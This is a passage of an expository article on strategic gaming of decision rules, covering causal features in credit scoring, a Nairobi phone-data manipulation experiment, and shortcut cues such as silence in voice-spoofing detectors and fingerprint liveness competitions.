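| Debts only | 5 | Pay off debts, for 8 | Does nothing |

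Both rules count debts, but debts affect the applicant's behaviour only under the rule that ignores the phone. Adding a causal feature to a rule achieves little as long as a proxy that is easier to change earns the same points. Removing the proxy ends the gaming, but the applicant improves only if approval is worth more than 8. If it is worth 5, the applicant is no more likely to repay than before.

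A rule that rewards a feature that doesn't cause the desired outcome can still encourage people to improve that outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature X causes the label Y, which in turn causes a feature Z. The rule pays people 1 for each unit of Z and ignores X. Suppose that raising Z alone by one unit costs 1, while raising X and Z together by one unit costs only 0.5. People will then raise both, and Y will rise with X. Similarly, a high exam mark does not cause knowledge, but studying may be an easier way to get one than cheating. To predict what a rule will encourage, the decision-maker needs to know both how the features and the outcome affect one another and how much it costs people to change the features.

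### What a causal-only rule can achieve

Gaming and improvement show up differently in the data. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) analyses a setting in which the outcome depends on causal features and on a factor the decision-maker cannot observe. Other features only correlate with that unobserved factor. If a classifier uses only these correlated features, every response to it is gaming.

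Suppose 100 applicants start at the pass mark and 90 of them would repay. Another 100 start two points lower, and 40 of them would repay. If everyone in the lower group games the score to gain two points without becoming more likely to repay, the lender sees 200 applicants with the same score, of whom 130, or 65%, will repay. A score that used to imply a 90% chance of repayment now implies 65%, which is concept drift. More data will not help the lender separate the two groups, because their scores are now the same.

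If a classifier uses only causal features, and those features are independent of the unobserved causes of repayment, applicants who raise their scores to the pass mark also raise their chance of repayment to the 90% associated with it. The distribution of scores changes but the chance of repayment at each score does not, so this is covariate shift.

Under stronger assumptions, a rule that uses only causal features can make no errors once people have responded to it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) proved this in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* for cases where an unobserved factor matters only within a limited range.

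Suppose applicants repay if their causal points plus an unseen factor of either +2 or −2 total at least 10. Those with 12 points or more always repay, and those with fewer than 8 never do. For those in between, repayment depends on the unseen factor. The lender sets the pass mark at 12, even though many applicants with fewer points would repay. Each point costs 4 to gain, so an applicant with 8 points would have to spend 16 to reach the pass mark. If approval is worth more than 16, everyone in the uncertain range moves up to 12 and becomes certain to repay. Anyone still below the pass mark would have defaulted, so the lender makes no mistakes.

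If approval is worth only 10, applicants with 9.5 points or fewer will not raise their scores. Those with between 8 and 9.5 points and an unseen factor of +2 would have repaid, but the lender rejects them.

The theorem therefore requires an uncertain range that people can leave by making a change of limited size, and people with enough at stake to make that change. The causal features and the unseen factor must fully determine the outcome, and more of a causal feature must never make the outcome worse. The difficulty of a change must be given by a standard measure of its size, such as straight-line distance. When all these conditions hold, higher stakes do no harm, but they may give applicants enough reason to game a rule that also uses correlated features.

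Chance usually plays some part in whether people repay, and then nobody can guarantee zero error. Góis and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee for this case, using cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes heavily. However people respond, the error of the best causal-only classifier stays below

H(U) + H(Y | X),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(U) is the uncertainty about the unseen factor, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome given the observed features. The error of a classifier that also uses correlated features has no such limit.

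This protection means giving up the information that correlated features carry about the unseen factor. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in the uncertain range would repay as they are, and a correlated feature matches the unseen factor for 90 of the 100.

| | Rule that uses the correlated feature | Causal-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 90 right | 50 right |
| Everyone does what it takes to pass | 50 right | 100 right |

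If no applicants respond to the rule, the lender makes 40 fewer correct decisions by discarding the correlated feature. If everyone can respond, applicants acquire that feature under the rule that uses it and become good borrowers under the rule that discards it. A lender who doesn't know how much applicants will respond can't tell which rule is better, even if the lender knows exactly which features are causal.

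Góis and colleagues tested their results mainly on synthetic data with one causal and one correlated feature. As simulated applicants gained more from approval, the best classifier gave less weight to the correlated feature, and eventually none. They then designed classifiers for applicants with one level of gain and tested them on applicants who gained more. Classifiers that used only the causal feature remained optimal, while those free to use both features made more errors. A further test took the values of the observed feature from real data. These results support the mathematics, but they don't show how often real lending meets the assumptions or how real borrowers behave.

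### Letting people's responses reveal the causes

A decision-maker who does not know which features are causal can sometimes find out from how people respond to its decision rule. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2021), Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues describe a university where success is predicted by both school grades and the make of car parents drive to visit day. If the university favours expensive cars, families will rent them, the correlation between cars and success will weaken, and the next version of the rule will give cars less weight. If it favours grades, students will work harder at school and do better at university, which confirms the link between grades and success.

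In effect, the applicants carry out the interventions. Bechavod and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model, periodically retraining on people's responses recovers the true weight of every feature that enough people have changed. Unmodified data would not be enough if the features were so closely correlated that several sets of weights fitted equally well. The proof assumes that the decision-maker sees the outcomes for the people who responded.

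It also assumes that the changes are real. Cheating raises an exam mark without raising mastery, so it can't show whether mastery and marks are causally connected. And if many applicants forge their payslips, the correlation between stated income and repayment will weaken, and a retrained model may give income too little weight even though real income affects repayment.

### When every change is gaming

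Forgery is the normal case in biometric checks and payment fraud. A forger cannot become the person his mask or recording imitates, and a thief cannot become the owner of the card he stole, so no rule can encourage them to improve. A causal-only rule isn't available either, because no feature the forger could change would make his claim true. The system has to rely on effects of the property instead, such as the way living skin reflects light, and these can sometimes be produced without their usual cause.

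A signal that can be imitated should be judged by how much it costs to produce without the property. Hardt and colleagues' reasoning implies that an attack is worthwhile if the cheapest input that passes the check costs less than a successful attack brings in. Genuine customers should also be able to produce the signal with almost no expense or effort, or the check will turn them away too.

A feature that is easy to change on average may still be worth using, because the difficulty may differ between the people a system should accept and those it should reject. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) note that a decision-maker may want to keep an easily changed feature if only the right people find it easy to change, and they compare this to economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling.

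Some signals are hard for attackers to remove because the attack depends on them. In the Apontador data, spammers could avoid suspicion by deleting a link to malware, but the message would then have had little purpose. Similarly, a thief is limited in where to send a stolen payment, because the money has to end up somewhere the thief can reach it.

People's inability to interpret a signal is weak evidence of how hard it is to imitate. The faint pattern spread over 10,000 pixels was invisible, yet a tiny change to each pixel was enough to reverse it. That change would be easy for someone who can edit the image file. It might be much harder for someone who has to hold a physical object up to a camera, so the difficulty depends on both the signal and the set-up.

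Cost per attempt can also be misleading, because an attacker may be able to reuse what they learned from earlier attempts. Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 learning how to pass a check, after which each successful attack costs 1 and brings in 10. A single attack would lose money, but the operation becomes profitable at the 112th success.

One lender judged applicants by their phone data. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report about a scam artist who spent several months studying the lender's approvals with 30 different SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

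### Paying people to fool a phone app

Digital lenders have become common in Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan in 2018. Their apps collect data on how applicants use their phones and turn it into a credit score. Customers know that their behaviour matters. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for larger loans was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in their mobile accounts. It is hard to say whether saving for this reason counts as gaming the score. Money that stays in the account might help a borrower repay, but money deposited just before an application and withdrawn afterwards would not.

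Björkegren and colleagues measured the cost of changing such signals in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use and paid people according to what it recorded. They used the app to try to predict personal traits, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. Making more calls for a week does not make someone a high earner, so every change in behaviour was gaming.

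In some weeks, the researchers paid participants an amount that did not depend on how they used their phones, to learn how people normally behaved. In other weeks, they paid each participant for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This let them estimate a cost c for each behaviour, assuming that a change of size d costs a person ½cd². Under this assumption, someone paid β cents per action will change the behaviour by β/c, because beyond that point the next action costs more than it earns.

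| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Predicted weekly change at 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, as one would expect, since they need another person's cooperation. The difference between incoming and outgoing texts was very small. Measures of how much a person's behaviour varied from day to day were harder to change than simple counts. Many of the individual estimates are rough. For example, in a direct comparison, paying 1 cent per text sent raised the number sent by about 25, with a standard error of 16.

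Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Gaming harms a linear rule because of these differences. If everyone sent exactly 29 more texts, subtracting a constant from every score would correct for it. But when some people send 20 more and others 40, the score partly measures skill at gaming.

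The researchers then compared two ways of choosing a rule. Each rule predicts a trait y from behaviour x, using a constant α and a weight β for each behaviour. Ordinary regression picks the values that minimise the average of

(y − α − βx)².

The manipulation-aware method replaces x with the behaviour it expects once the rule is in force, and minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

with c varying from person to person. A larger weight now has a drawback, because it gives people a reason to change the behaviour. Both methods could use at most three behaviours.

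For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The manipulation-aware rule paid 0.54 cents for each call made and deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It gave no weight to the total number of texts received, but deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

In the final stage, participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they were high earners. The researchers randomly decided who would face which rule. They told some participants only which trait the app was looking for, and gave others the full formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviours. The table shows the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true traits, averaged over all the traits. (It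 is the root mean squared error.)

| | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Payment, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Payment, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The manipulation-aware rule performed slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game it, and 11% better when people knew the formula. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the manipulation-aware rule and disclosing it raised error by only 9.3% over the ordinary rule's error under secrecy, or about 11% over the manipulation-aware rule's own error under secrecy.

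The size of the effect changed between versions of the analysis, but its direction stayed the same. The 2020 version gave 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the manipulation-aware one. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) gave 17% and 6%. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant.

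There are two reasons not to read these percentages as estimates for lending in general. Phone use predicted the traits only weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation in income and in test performance. The choice of traits also favoured a visible effect. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge that they preferred traits for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, and that such traits tend to be more sensitive to manipulation.

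Secrecy gave the ordinary rule some protection. When participants knew only the trait, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they knew the formula. Few of the individual changes were statistically significant in either group. However, the participants had a week and stood to gain a few dollars, while the man with the 30 SIM cards had months and stood to gain far more.

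Excluding the behaviours that are easiest to change would lose information that lenders could keep by giving those behaviours a smaller weight. Some of the most predictive behaviours, including the phone's average battery level, were easy to change. In simulations based on the experiment, the manipulation-aware method did better than exclusion.

Retraining on people's responses is another common remedy, but it can fail, as a separate simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows. They chose the numbers so that manipulation would do a lot of damage, with half of the simulated people able to game the rule ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After retraining on those responses, the new rule's error was 1.90 on its training data and 1,491 in use, because people had changed their behaviour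 again. Further retraining alternated between similar rules without converging. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of 6.86 in use, although its error of 7.27 on the training data would have made it look like the worst of them.

All of this depends on decent estimates of how hard each behaviour is to change, and experiments like the one in Nairobi are expensive. The researchers tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, including academics in related fields and staff of the centre that ran the study, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different phone behaviours. The respondents generally underestimated the difficulty, and their estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the measured values. In simulations where people knew the formula, rules based on these guesses still predicted income much better than ordinary rules did, but the guesses made almost no difference for the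 intelligence test.

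## What do voice-spoofing detectors learn from their training data?

A voice-spoofing detector has to rely on traces that forgery leaves in a recording, but its training doesn't specify which ones. It learns whatever separates the genuine recordings from the fakes in its training data, and that may have little to do with how a synthetic voice sounds.

### The task and the ASVspoof data

A speaker verification system accepts a caller if their voice is similar enough to an earlier sample of the customer's. An attacker can try to pass with synthetic speech, in which a program reads text in the customer's voice, with converted speech, in which a program makes one person sound like another, or by replaying a recording of the customer. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloning programs now need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, and that listeners can no longer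 tell the best results from real recordings. A spoofing detector therefore works alongside the verification system and scores how likely the recording is to be genuine, regardless of who is speaking.

Much of the research on these detectors uses data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015. The organisers release labelled recordings for training, and teams submit scores for a separate test set. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes an edition with 63 teams and two parts. The "logical access" part has synthetic and converted speech that reaches the system without passing through a loudspeaker, and the "physical access" part has replayed speech. For the next edition, the organisers added the effects of compression and transmission and supplied no matching training data. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that teams detected synthetic speech about as well as before, but had difficulty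 detecting speech replayed in real rooms.

Most of the experiments below use the logical-access data from 2019. The training recordings contain six kinds of attack and the test recordings contain thirteen, most of which do not appear in the training recordings. A low error rate on the test therefore seems to show that a detector can recognise fakes in general.

### How silence came to predict the label

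*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. People who build speech synthesisers usually trim the silence from their training recordings because arbitrary pauses make training harder. As a result, the synthesisers' output starts and ends with speech.

To find out how much this revealed, they trained a small network using only the length of the silence at the start, in seconds, and no audio. Its equal error rate (EER) on the test set was 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

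They then trained three larger networks on the recordings themselves, with and without the silence. The table gives the networks' EERs on the development set, which contains the same six attacks as the training data, and on the test set.

| Network | Known attacks, silence kept | Known attacks, trimmed | Test set, silence kept | Test set, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 27.2% |
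| CNN-GRU | 0.2% | 0.7% | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 0.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without the silence, the networks still recognised most of the attacks they had trained on, but their error on the test set more than tripled. Much of their apparent ability to detect new attacks had come from silence, which both the old and new attacks lacked. Testing on unseen attacks does not reveal a shortcut that all the attacks share, and the same is true when testing face and fingerprint checks.

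The shortcut was also present in the next edition, in 2021. RawNet2, one of the organisers' baseline detectors for that year, had an EER of 3.6% on the 2019 test set when it trained on audio with silence and 15.5% when it trained on audio without it. On the 2021 data, the same change raised its EER from 6.3% to 20.8% in the deepfake task and from 10.4% to 27.4% in the logical-access task.

These increases probably overstate how much the detectors relied on the length of the silence. Silence in a real recording contains faint background and microphone noise, which a synthesiser may fail to imitate, and trimming removes this noise along with the length. Müller and colleagues regard the noise as legitimate evidence. The network given only the length shows that length alone helps distinguish real from synthetic speech in this data, but the larger networks might have used something else. Their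 error rates did not improve when the researchers added the length as an extra input, which suggests that they were already using it.

### Perfect or worse than chance

Silence got into the data by accident, but Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) added cues deliberately in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. They altered every recording of one class in the 2019 training data and every recording of one class in the test data, then retrained the detectors. They used five alterations that have no bearing on whether a voice is real: white noise, MP3 compression, a change of loudness, the blanking of passages without speech, and μ-law encoding, which stores sound with fewer distinct levels.

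Sahidullah and colleagues, who include the same four researchers, repeated the experiment with a newer neural detector. White noise could make both this detector and an older statistical one get nearly every label backwards. Three of the other alterations gave more varied results. Each cell has two figures, one for each way of choosing the classes.

| Alteration | Statistical detector, same class altered in training and test | Statistical detector, opposite classes | Neural detector, same class | Neural detector, opposite classes |
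|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 97.9% | 0.9%, 0.5% | 36.0%, 36.0% |
| Blanked pauses | 2.4%, 0.6% | 81.7%, 90.5% | 1.3%, 0.6% | 1.9%, 27.1% |
| μ-law encoding | 0.4%, 0.4% | 78.8%, 82.0% | 2.0%, 1.6% | 2.3%, 1.6% |

The statistical detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 7.9% on the unaltered data. The same design could look perfect or far worse than chance, depending only on which files the researchers had compressed.

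To check how much noise and compression alone make fakes harder to recognise, Sahidullah and colleagues altered both classes in the test data and neither in the training data. White noise raised the neural detector's error to 14.7%, so it does make the task harder, but not by enough to explain an error near 100%.

They also trained detectors on the original recordings, then altered only the fakes or only the genuine recordings in the test, which reveals cues already in the original data. Blanking the pauses in the fakes lowered the statistical detector's error to 1.8%, while blanking them in the genuine recordings raised it to 87.2%. The detector had evidently learned from the unaltered data that natural pauses indicate a genuine recording. Compression had a similar but smaller effect, with errors of 4.0% and 61.3%.

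The neural detector's error stayed below 2% whichever class had its pauses blanked, but it may still have used silence. Blanking replaces the faint noise in a pause with zeros but doesn't change the pause's length, and Müller and colleagues had found that length alone was informative.

### A model of the scores

An error rate shows that something has changed but not which class of scores moved, or how far. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore describe the score of each test recording i with a formula:

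sᵢ = μ + d·yᵢ + β·uᵢ + bᵢ + εᵢ.

Recording i has the score sᵢ and the label yᵢ, which is 1 for a genuine recording and 0 for a fake. Leaving the other terms aside, μ is the average score of the fakes and d is how much higher the genuine recordings score. The suspected cue is described by uᵢ, and β is the change in score for each unit of uᵢ. Recordings from the same group, such as the same speaker, share a random offset bᵢ, and the random term εᵢ covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Statisticians call this a linear mixed-effects model because it combines effects that are the same for all recordings with effects that vary at random between groups.

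In the interventional approach, the analyst alters the data and records the alteration in uᵢ, which has two parts. The first is 0 if the test recording received the same treatment as the genuine training recordings and 1 if it received a different one. The second is defined the same way for the fake training recordings. Their coefficients are β<sub>gen</sub> and β<sub>fake</sub>, respectively.

Suppose that the genuine recordings contain added noise in both the training and the test data. A genuine test recording then matches the genuine training recordings and differs from the fake ones, so its average score is μ + d + β<sub>fake</sub>. For a fake test recording it is the other way round, and its average score is μ + β<sub>gen</sub>. The gap between the classes is

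d + β<sub>fake</sub> − β<sub>gen</sub>.

If the noise moves to the fakes in the test data, the two coefficients swap and the gap becomes d + β<sub>gen</sub> − β<sub>fake</sub>. The researchers treat the coefficients as equal and opposite, β<sub>fake</sub> = β\* and β<sub>gen</sub> = −β\*, which simplifies the gaps to d + 2β\* and d − 2β\*. A cue reverses the detector's answers when 2β\* is larger than d. The table applies this to their estimates for the statistical detector, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

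| Alteration | d | β\* | Gap, same class altered | Gap, opposite classes altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.120 | 0.533 | 1.19 | −0.95 |
| MP3 compression | 0.287 | 0.513 | 1.31 | −0.74 |
| Blanked pauses | 0.243 | 0.341 | 0.93 | −0.44 |
| μ-law encoding | 0.549 | 0.173 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Loudness | 0.806 | 0.002 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

For a light version of the neural detector, β\* was 0.598 for noise, 0.379 for MP3 compression, 0.236 for μ-law encoding, 0.089 for blanked pauses and 0.008 for loudness. Noise and compression were the strongest cues for both detectors, and loudness had almost no effect on either.

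### Measuring a cue without changing it

Altered data shows what a detector can learn. To find out what it has learned from a dataset as it stands, Sahidullah and colleagues also use an observational approach, in which the analyst leaves the recordings alone and measures a suspected cue w in each of them. They chose the share of the recording that contains no speech and the estimated level of noise. From the training data, they worked out how common each value is in the two classes and converted it into

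ℓᵢ = log [p(wᵢ | genuine) / p(wᵢ | fake)].

An ℓ of 0 means the cue is uninformative about the label, and a positive ℓ means the cue looks more like that of a genuine recording. In a dataset without the shortcut, a detector using only ℓ would have an equal error rate (EER) of 50%. On the 2019 data, the EER was 34.1% for noise and 20.5% for the share of the recording without speech.

They then used ℓ as the cue in the formula, with a separate β for each class and an additional random offset for each kind of attack.

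| | Statistical detector | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share without speech: d | 1.47 | 7.63 |
| Share without speech: β for genuine recordings | 3.78 | 3.89 |
| Share without speech: β for fakes | −2.67 | −1.49 |
| Noise: d | 2.83 | 9.49 |
| Noise: β for genuine recordings | −0.38 | −0.18 |
| Noise: β for fakes | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The coefficients are much larger for silence than for noise, but they exaggerate the difference in effect because ℓ varies less for silence. Within a class, its standard deviation is about 0.40 for silence and 1.32 for noise. For a genuine recording, a change of one standard deviation in silence therefore corresponds to a difference of about 1.5 in the statistical detector's score, as much as the difference d between the classes. For the neural detector, it corresponds to about 1.6, or a fifth of that detector's d. The corresponding figures for noise are 0.5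 and 0.2, respectively.

The negative coefficients for fakes are harder to explain. If the detectors simply gave higher scores to recordings with genuine-looking silence, fakes with such silence should have scored higher, but they scored lower. Silence in the fakes might be correlated with something else, such as the program that produced them. Observational evidence can show that a cue and a score vary together without showing that one affects the other.

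### The same problem in speaker verification

Sahidullah and colleagues also applied the observational approach to speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Two clips from the same video share a microphone and a room as well as a speaker, so a system could match them by the background. The researchers tested a standard neural system on about 580,000 pairs of clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, and varied which pairs they included.

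| Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording | Different gender, different country | 0.11% |
| Same recording | Same gender, same country | 0.39% |
| Different recordings | Different gender, different country | 0.69% |
| Different recordings | Different gender, same country | 0.83% |
| Different recordings | Same gender, different country | 1.59% |
| Different recordings | Same gender, same country | 2.63% |

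One unchanged system's error rate varied by a factor of 24 depending on which pairs were chosen. In the linear model, sharing a speaker raised a pair's similarity score by 0.534, and sharing a recording raised it by a further 0.171. Sharing a gender added 0.009, and sharing a country added 0.011.

Some engineers see no harm in easy pairs, since real customers call from the same phone and many impostors differ in gender from the customer. Sahidullah and colleagues accept this argument for a system with one particular use. They don't accept success on easy pairs as evidence that the system can compare voices, because the phone or room cues that helped it may be absent elsewhere.

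### Can a linear formula describe a neural network?

A neural network's score is a highly nonlinear function of the sound, while the formula just adds up separate effects. Sahidullah and colleagues defend the formula because they are explaining the scores to people, who need simple explanations. They report that it accounts for 78% to 88% of the variation in the scores in the observational analyses.

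That figure includes the random terms. For the statistical spoofing detector, the variance was about 9 between kinds of attack, 0.1 between speakers, and 2.7 for the unexplained remainder, so much of the good fit comes from knowing which program made each fake. In the interventional analysis, which had no term for the kind of attack, the formula left 77% to 95% of the variation in that detector's scores unexplained.

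Two of its results also fit the error rates poorly. For μ-law encoding on opposite classes, the formula gives a gap of +0.20, so genuine recordings should still score higher on average, but the measured EERs of 79% and 82% suggest that spoofed recordings scored higher. In speaker verification, gender and country have almost the same coefficient, yet matching the gender raised the EER from 0.69% to 1.59%, while matching the country raised it only to 0.83%. A coefficient describes the average pair, but errors come from the few different-speaker pairs that sound most alike. The formula is useful for ranking suspected cues and seeing which class they affect, but a cue with a small coefficient can still cause many of the errors.

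### Which cues to suspect

Both approaches can test only the cues that someone has thought of, so a dataset that passes every test can still contain an untested cue. An analyst has to choose an alteration or write a program that measures the cue. Sahidullah and colleagues acknowledge that they needed their knowledge of speech to do this, and they expect that a fully automatic search for shortcuts would require additional, stronger assumptions. Methods that look inside a model may suggest more cues to test.

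After criticism of their earlier data, the ASVspoof organisers looked for shortcuts in their newest dataset. Another paper called *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) lists the five they found: peak level, length of the opening silence, length of the closing silence, total length and average energy. Some synthesisers, for example, always scale their output to the same peak level. The organisers scaled every recording to the same peak, trimmed the silences at random points and cut out a passage of random length. Afterwards, each of the five measurements had nearly the same distribution in genuine and spoofed speech. They also removed details such as the title of the audiobook a speaker was reading.

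They did this for the development and test data but left the training data unchanged, to encourage teams to find methods that avoid shortcuts. A detector trained in the ordinary way can therefore still learn all five cues, but it can't rely on them in the test.

### Silence in a current detector

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested whether silence still matters to a detector built on XLS-R, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. They distinguish three things that a recording can contain: traces that synthesis leaves in the voice, by-products of preparing the file, and effects of the channel, such as a phone line, that are unrelated to whether the voice is real. A detector has a shortcut if a by-product correlates with the label in the training data and the detector's internal representation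 of a recording still depends on that by-product when the traces of synthesis are held fixed.

Adding silence before or after the speech is a convenient test because it changes a by-product without changing the voice. Other interventions are harder to interpret. For example, removing all sound below 2 kHz from both classes made every detector much worse, presumably because it removed real evidence of synthesis.

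The results are given as a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two error rates in which 0 is perfect. One version of the detector was trained on the 2019 data with random distortions of the sound. When the test fakes began with four seconds of silence, its cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26. That is a factor of more than 60, partly because the starting cost was so small. A second version was also trained on recordings with trimmed silences, background noise and simulated phone compression. Its cost rose from 0.203 to about 0.30.

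Four seconds is much longer than the silences in the training data, so the first version might have been reacting to any unfamiliar input. But adding the same silence to the genuine recordings as well caused no further harm. The detector misjudged the fakes rather than the genuine recordings, as one would expect if it had learned that long silences indicate a genuine recording. Phone compression, by contrast, affected both versions about equally, with cost increases of 81% and 68% in one comparison. Rubio and colleagues take this as a sign of an ordinary change in conditions, which harms any detector whatever cues it has learned.

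Adding the ASVspoof 5 training recordings reduced the first version's detection cost under the silence test from 0.26 to about 0.10, still many times its cost of 0.006 on unaltered recordings. The added recordings have the same imbalance in silence because the organisers had not corrected it in the training data.

Removing the shortcut did not improve the detector's benchmark performance. The second version was far less sensitive to silence, but its detection cost on the ordinary 2019 test set was about 50 times that of the first. The first version's detection cost was still slightly lower when silence was added to the fakes.

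### Performance outside the benchmark

Rubio and colleagues report that detectors with very low error rates on benchmarks frequently fail on new datasets or attacks, whatever their design. Their own detectors did worse on the 2021 logical-access data, which contains fakes from the same synthesis programs as the 2019 data but adds phone and internet-call compression and removes the leading silences from the genuine recordings. The first version's detection cost rose from 0.004 to 0.302, and the second's from 0.203 to 0.442. The second version's cost rose proportionally less, but the first version's was still lower. The size of the drop in performance between datasets suggests how much a detector relied on the old one, but it is a poor guide to which detector to use.

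The ASVspoof 5 challenge used speech recorded in less controlled conditions than earlier editions, which had taken most of their genuine speech from about 100 people in a sound-insulated studio. The new recordings come from almost 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks aloud at home or at work with their own equipment. The test set has 16 attacks absent from the training data. Some are adversarial attacks, which filter the fake speech to mislead a detector or a speaker verification system.

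The first *ASVspoof 5* paper (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The "closed" rules allowed teams to train their detectors only on the supplied data, while the "open" rules also allowed them to use networks already trained on large collections of other speech.

| Detector | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | 36.0% |
| AASIST (baseline) | 29.1% |
| Best team, closed rules | 8.6% |
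| Best team, open rules | 2.6% |

In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, RawNet2 had an EER of 3.6% on the 2019 test set. Its EER was ten times higher here, even though the organisers had retrained it on the new training data. The organisers suggest that lower sound quality and stronger attacks caused the increase. The lack of silence in the test recordings may also have contributed, since RawNet2 could still learn to use that cue from the training recordings.

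The best open result shows that large pre-trained networks can cope with many new attacks, though not equally well. In their 2026 analysis of the challenge, Wang and colleagues found that the hardest attack under the closed rules was an old-fashioned synthesiser that joins pieces of recorded speech, while two modern cloning programs were the easiest. Under the open rules, the old synthesiser was among the easiest, and a different cloning program was the hardest. Doing well against the most advanced fakes therefore did not guarantee doing well against older ones. Recordings compressed with Encodec, which uses a neural network, were the hardest to judge under both sets of rules.

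The EER also doesn't show how well a detector works with a threshold fixed in advance, as it would be in use. It is calculated at the best possible threshold, which nobody can find without knowing the true labels. When the organisers fixed the threshold in advance, the detector with the 2.6% EER accepted every recording, including all the fakes. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, but the threshold was meant for a different scale. A simple conversion of the scores largely solved the problem, and the third-place team had avoided it by adjusting its scores beforehand.

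ASVspoof 5 is still a benchmark, and its audiobook readings do not sound like customers' phone calls. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) points out that collecting speech from volunteers raises doubts about label quality and the recordings' origin, and that the methods of making the attacks are partly undisclosed, which makes the results harder to reproduce. The organisers withhold some of those methods for ethical reasons, so outside researchers have less opportunity to look for a sixth shortcut.

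## Do face and fingerprint checks withstand attacks they have not seen?

Like voice checks, face and fingerprint checks have two parts. A matcher determines whose trait is being shown, and a detector determines whether it comes from a live person at the sensor. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a photo or a mask. A good copy resembles the customer and will often get past the matcher, so stopping it depends on the detector. Detectors now rely mostly on learned signals.

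### Two judgements about one sample

A system that checks separately whether a person is alive and whether the face matches the customer's can get both answers right and still make the wrong decision. A thief wearing a mask of the customer's face is alive, and the mask matches. The bank needs to know whether the matching face belongs to the living person, which doesn't follow from those two answers.

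LivDet, a series of public competitions for fingerprint checks that began in 2009, scores how well systems judge whether a finger is genuine and whether it is the right person's, both separately and together. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for three systems that read a finger pressed on a scanner, one from the team UNIFESP and the others from the companies Dermalog and JIIOV. In the table, the "full system" accepts a finger only if it seems both genuine and the right person's.

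| Entry | Genuine fingers judged fake | Fakes judged genuine | Genuine users rejected by the full system | Fakes accepted by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 16.4% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Dermalog | 1.0% | 96.2% | 18.8% | 50.7% |
| JIIOV | 1.3% | 27.3% | 19.2% | 16.5% |

UNIFESP's full system accepted almost no fakes, but it also rejected nearly every genuine user, so it did about as well as a system that rejects everyone. Dermalog's liveness score stopped hardly any fakes, but its matching stopped about half. In another round, which scored liveness without matching, Dermalog's entry missed only 1% to 3% of conventional fakes, so the 96% probably reflects how the company set up its combined entry rather than the limits of what its features can detect.

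### Why no cue is liveness itself

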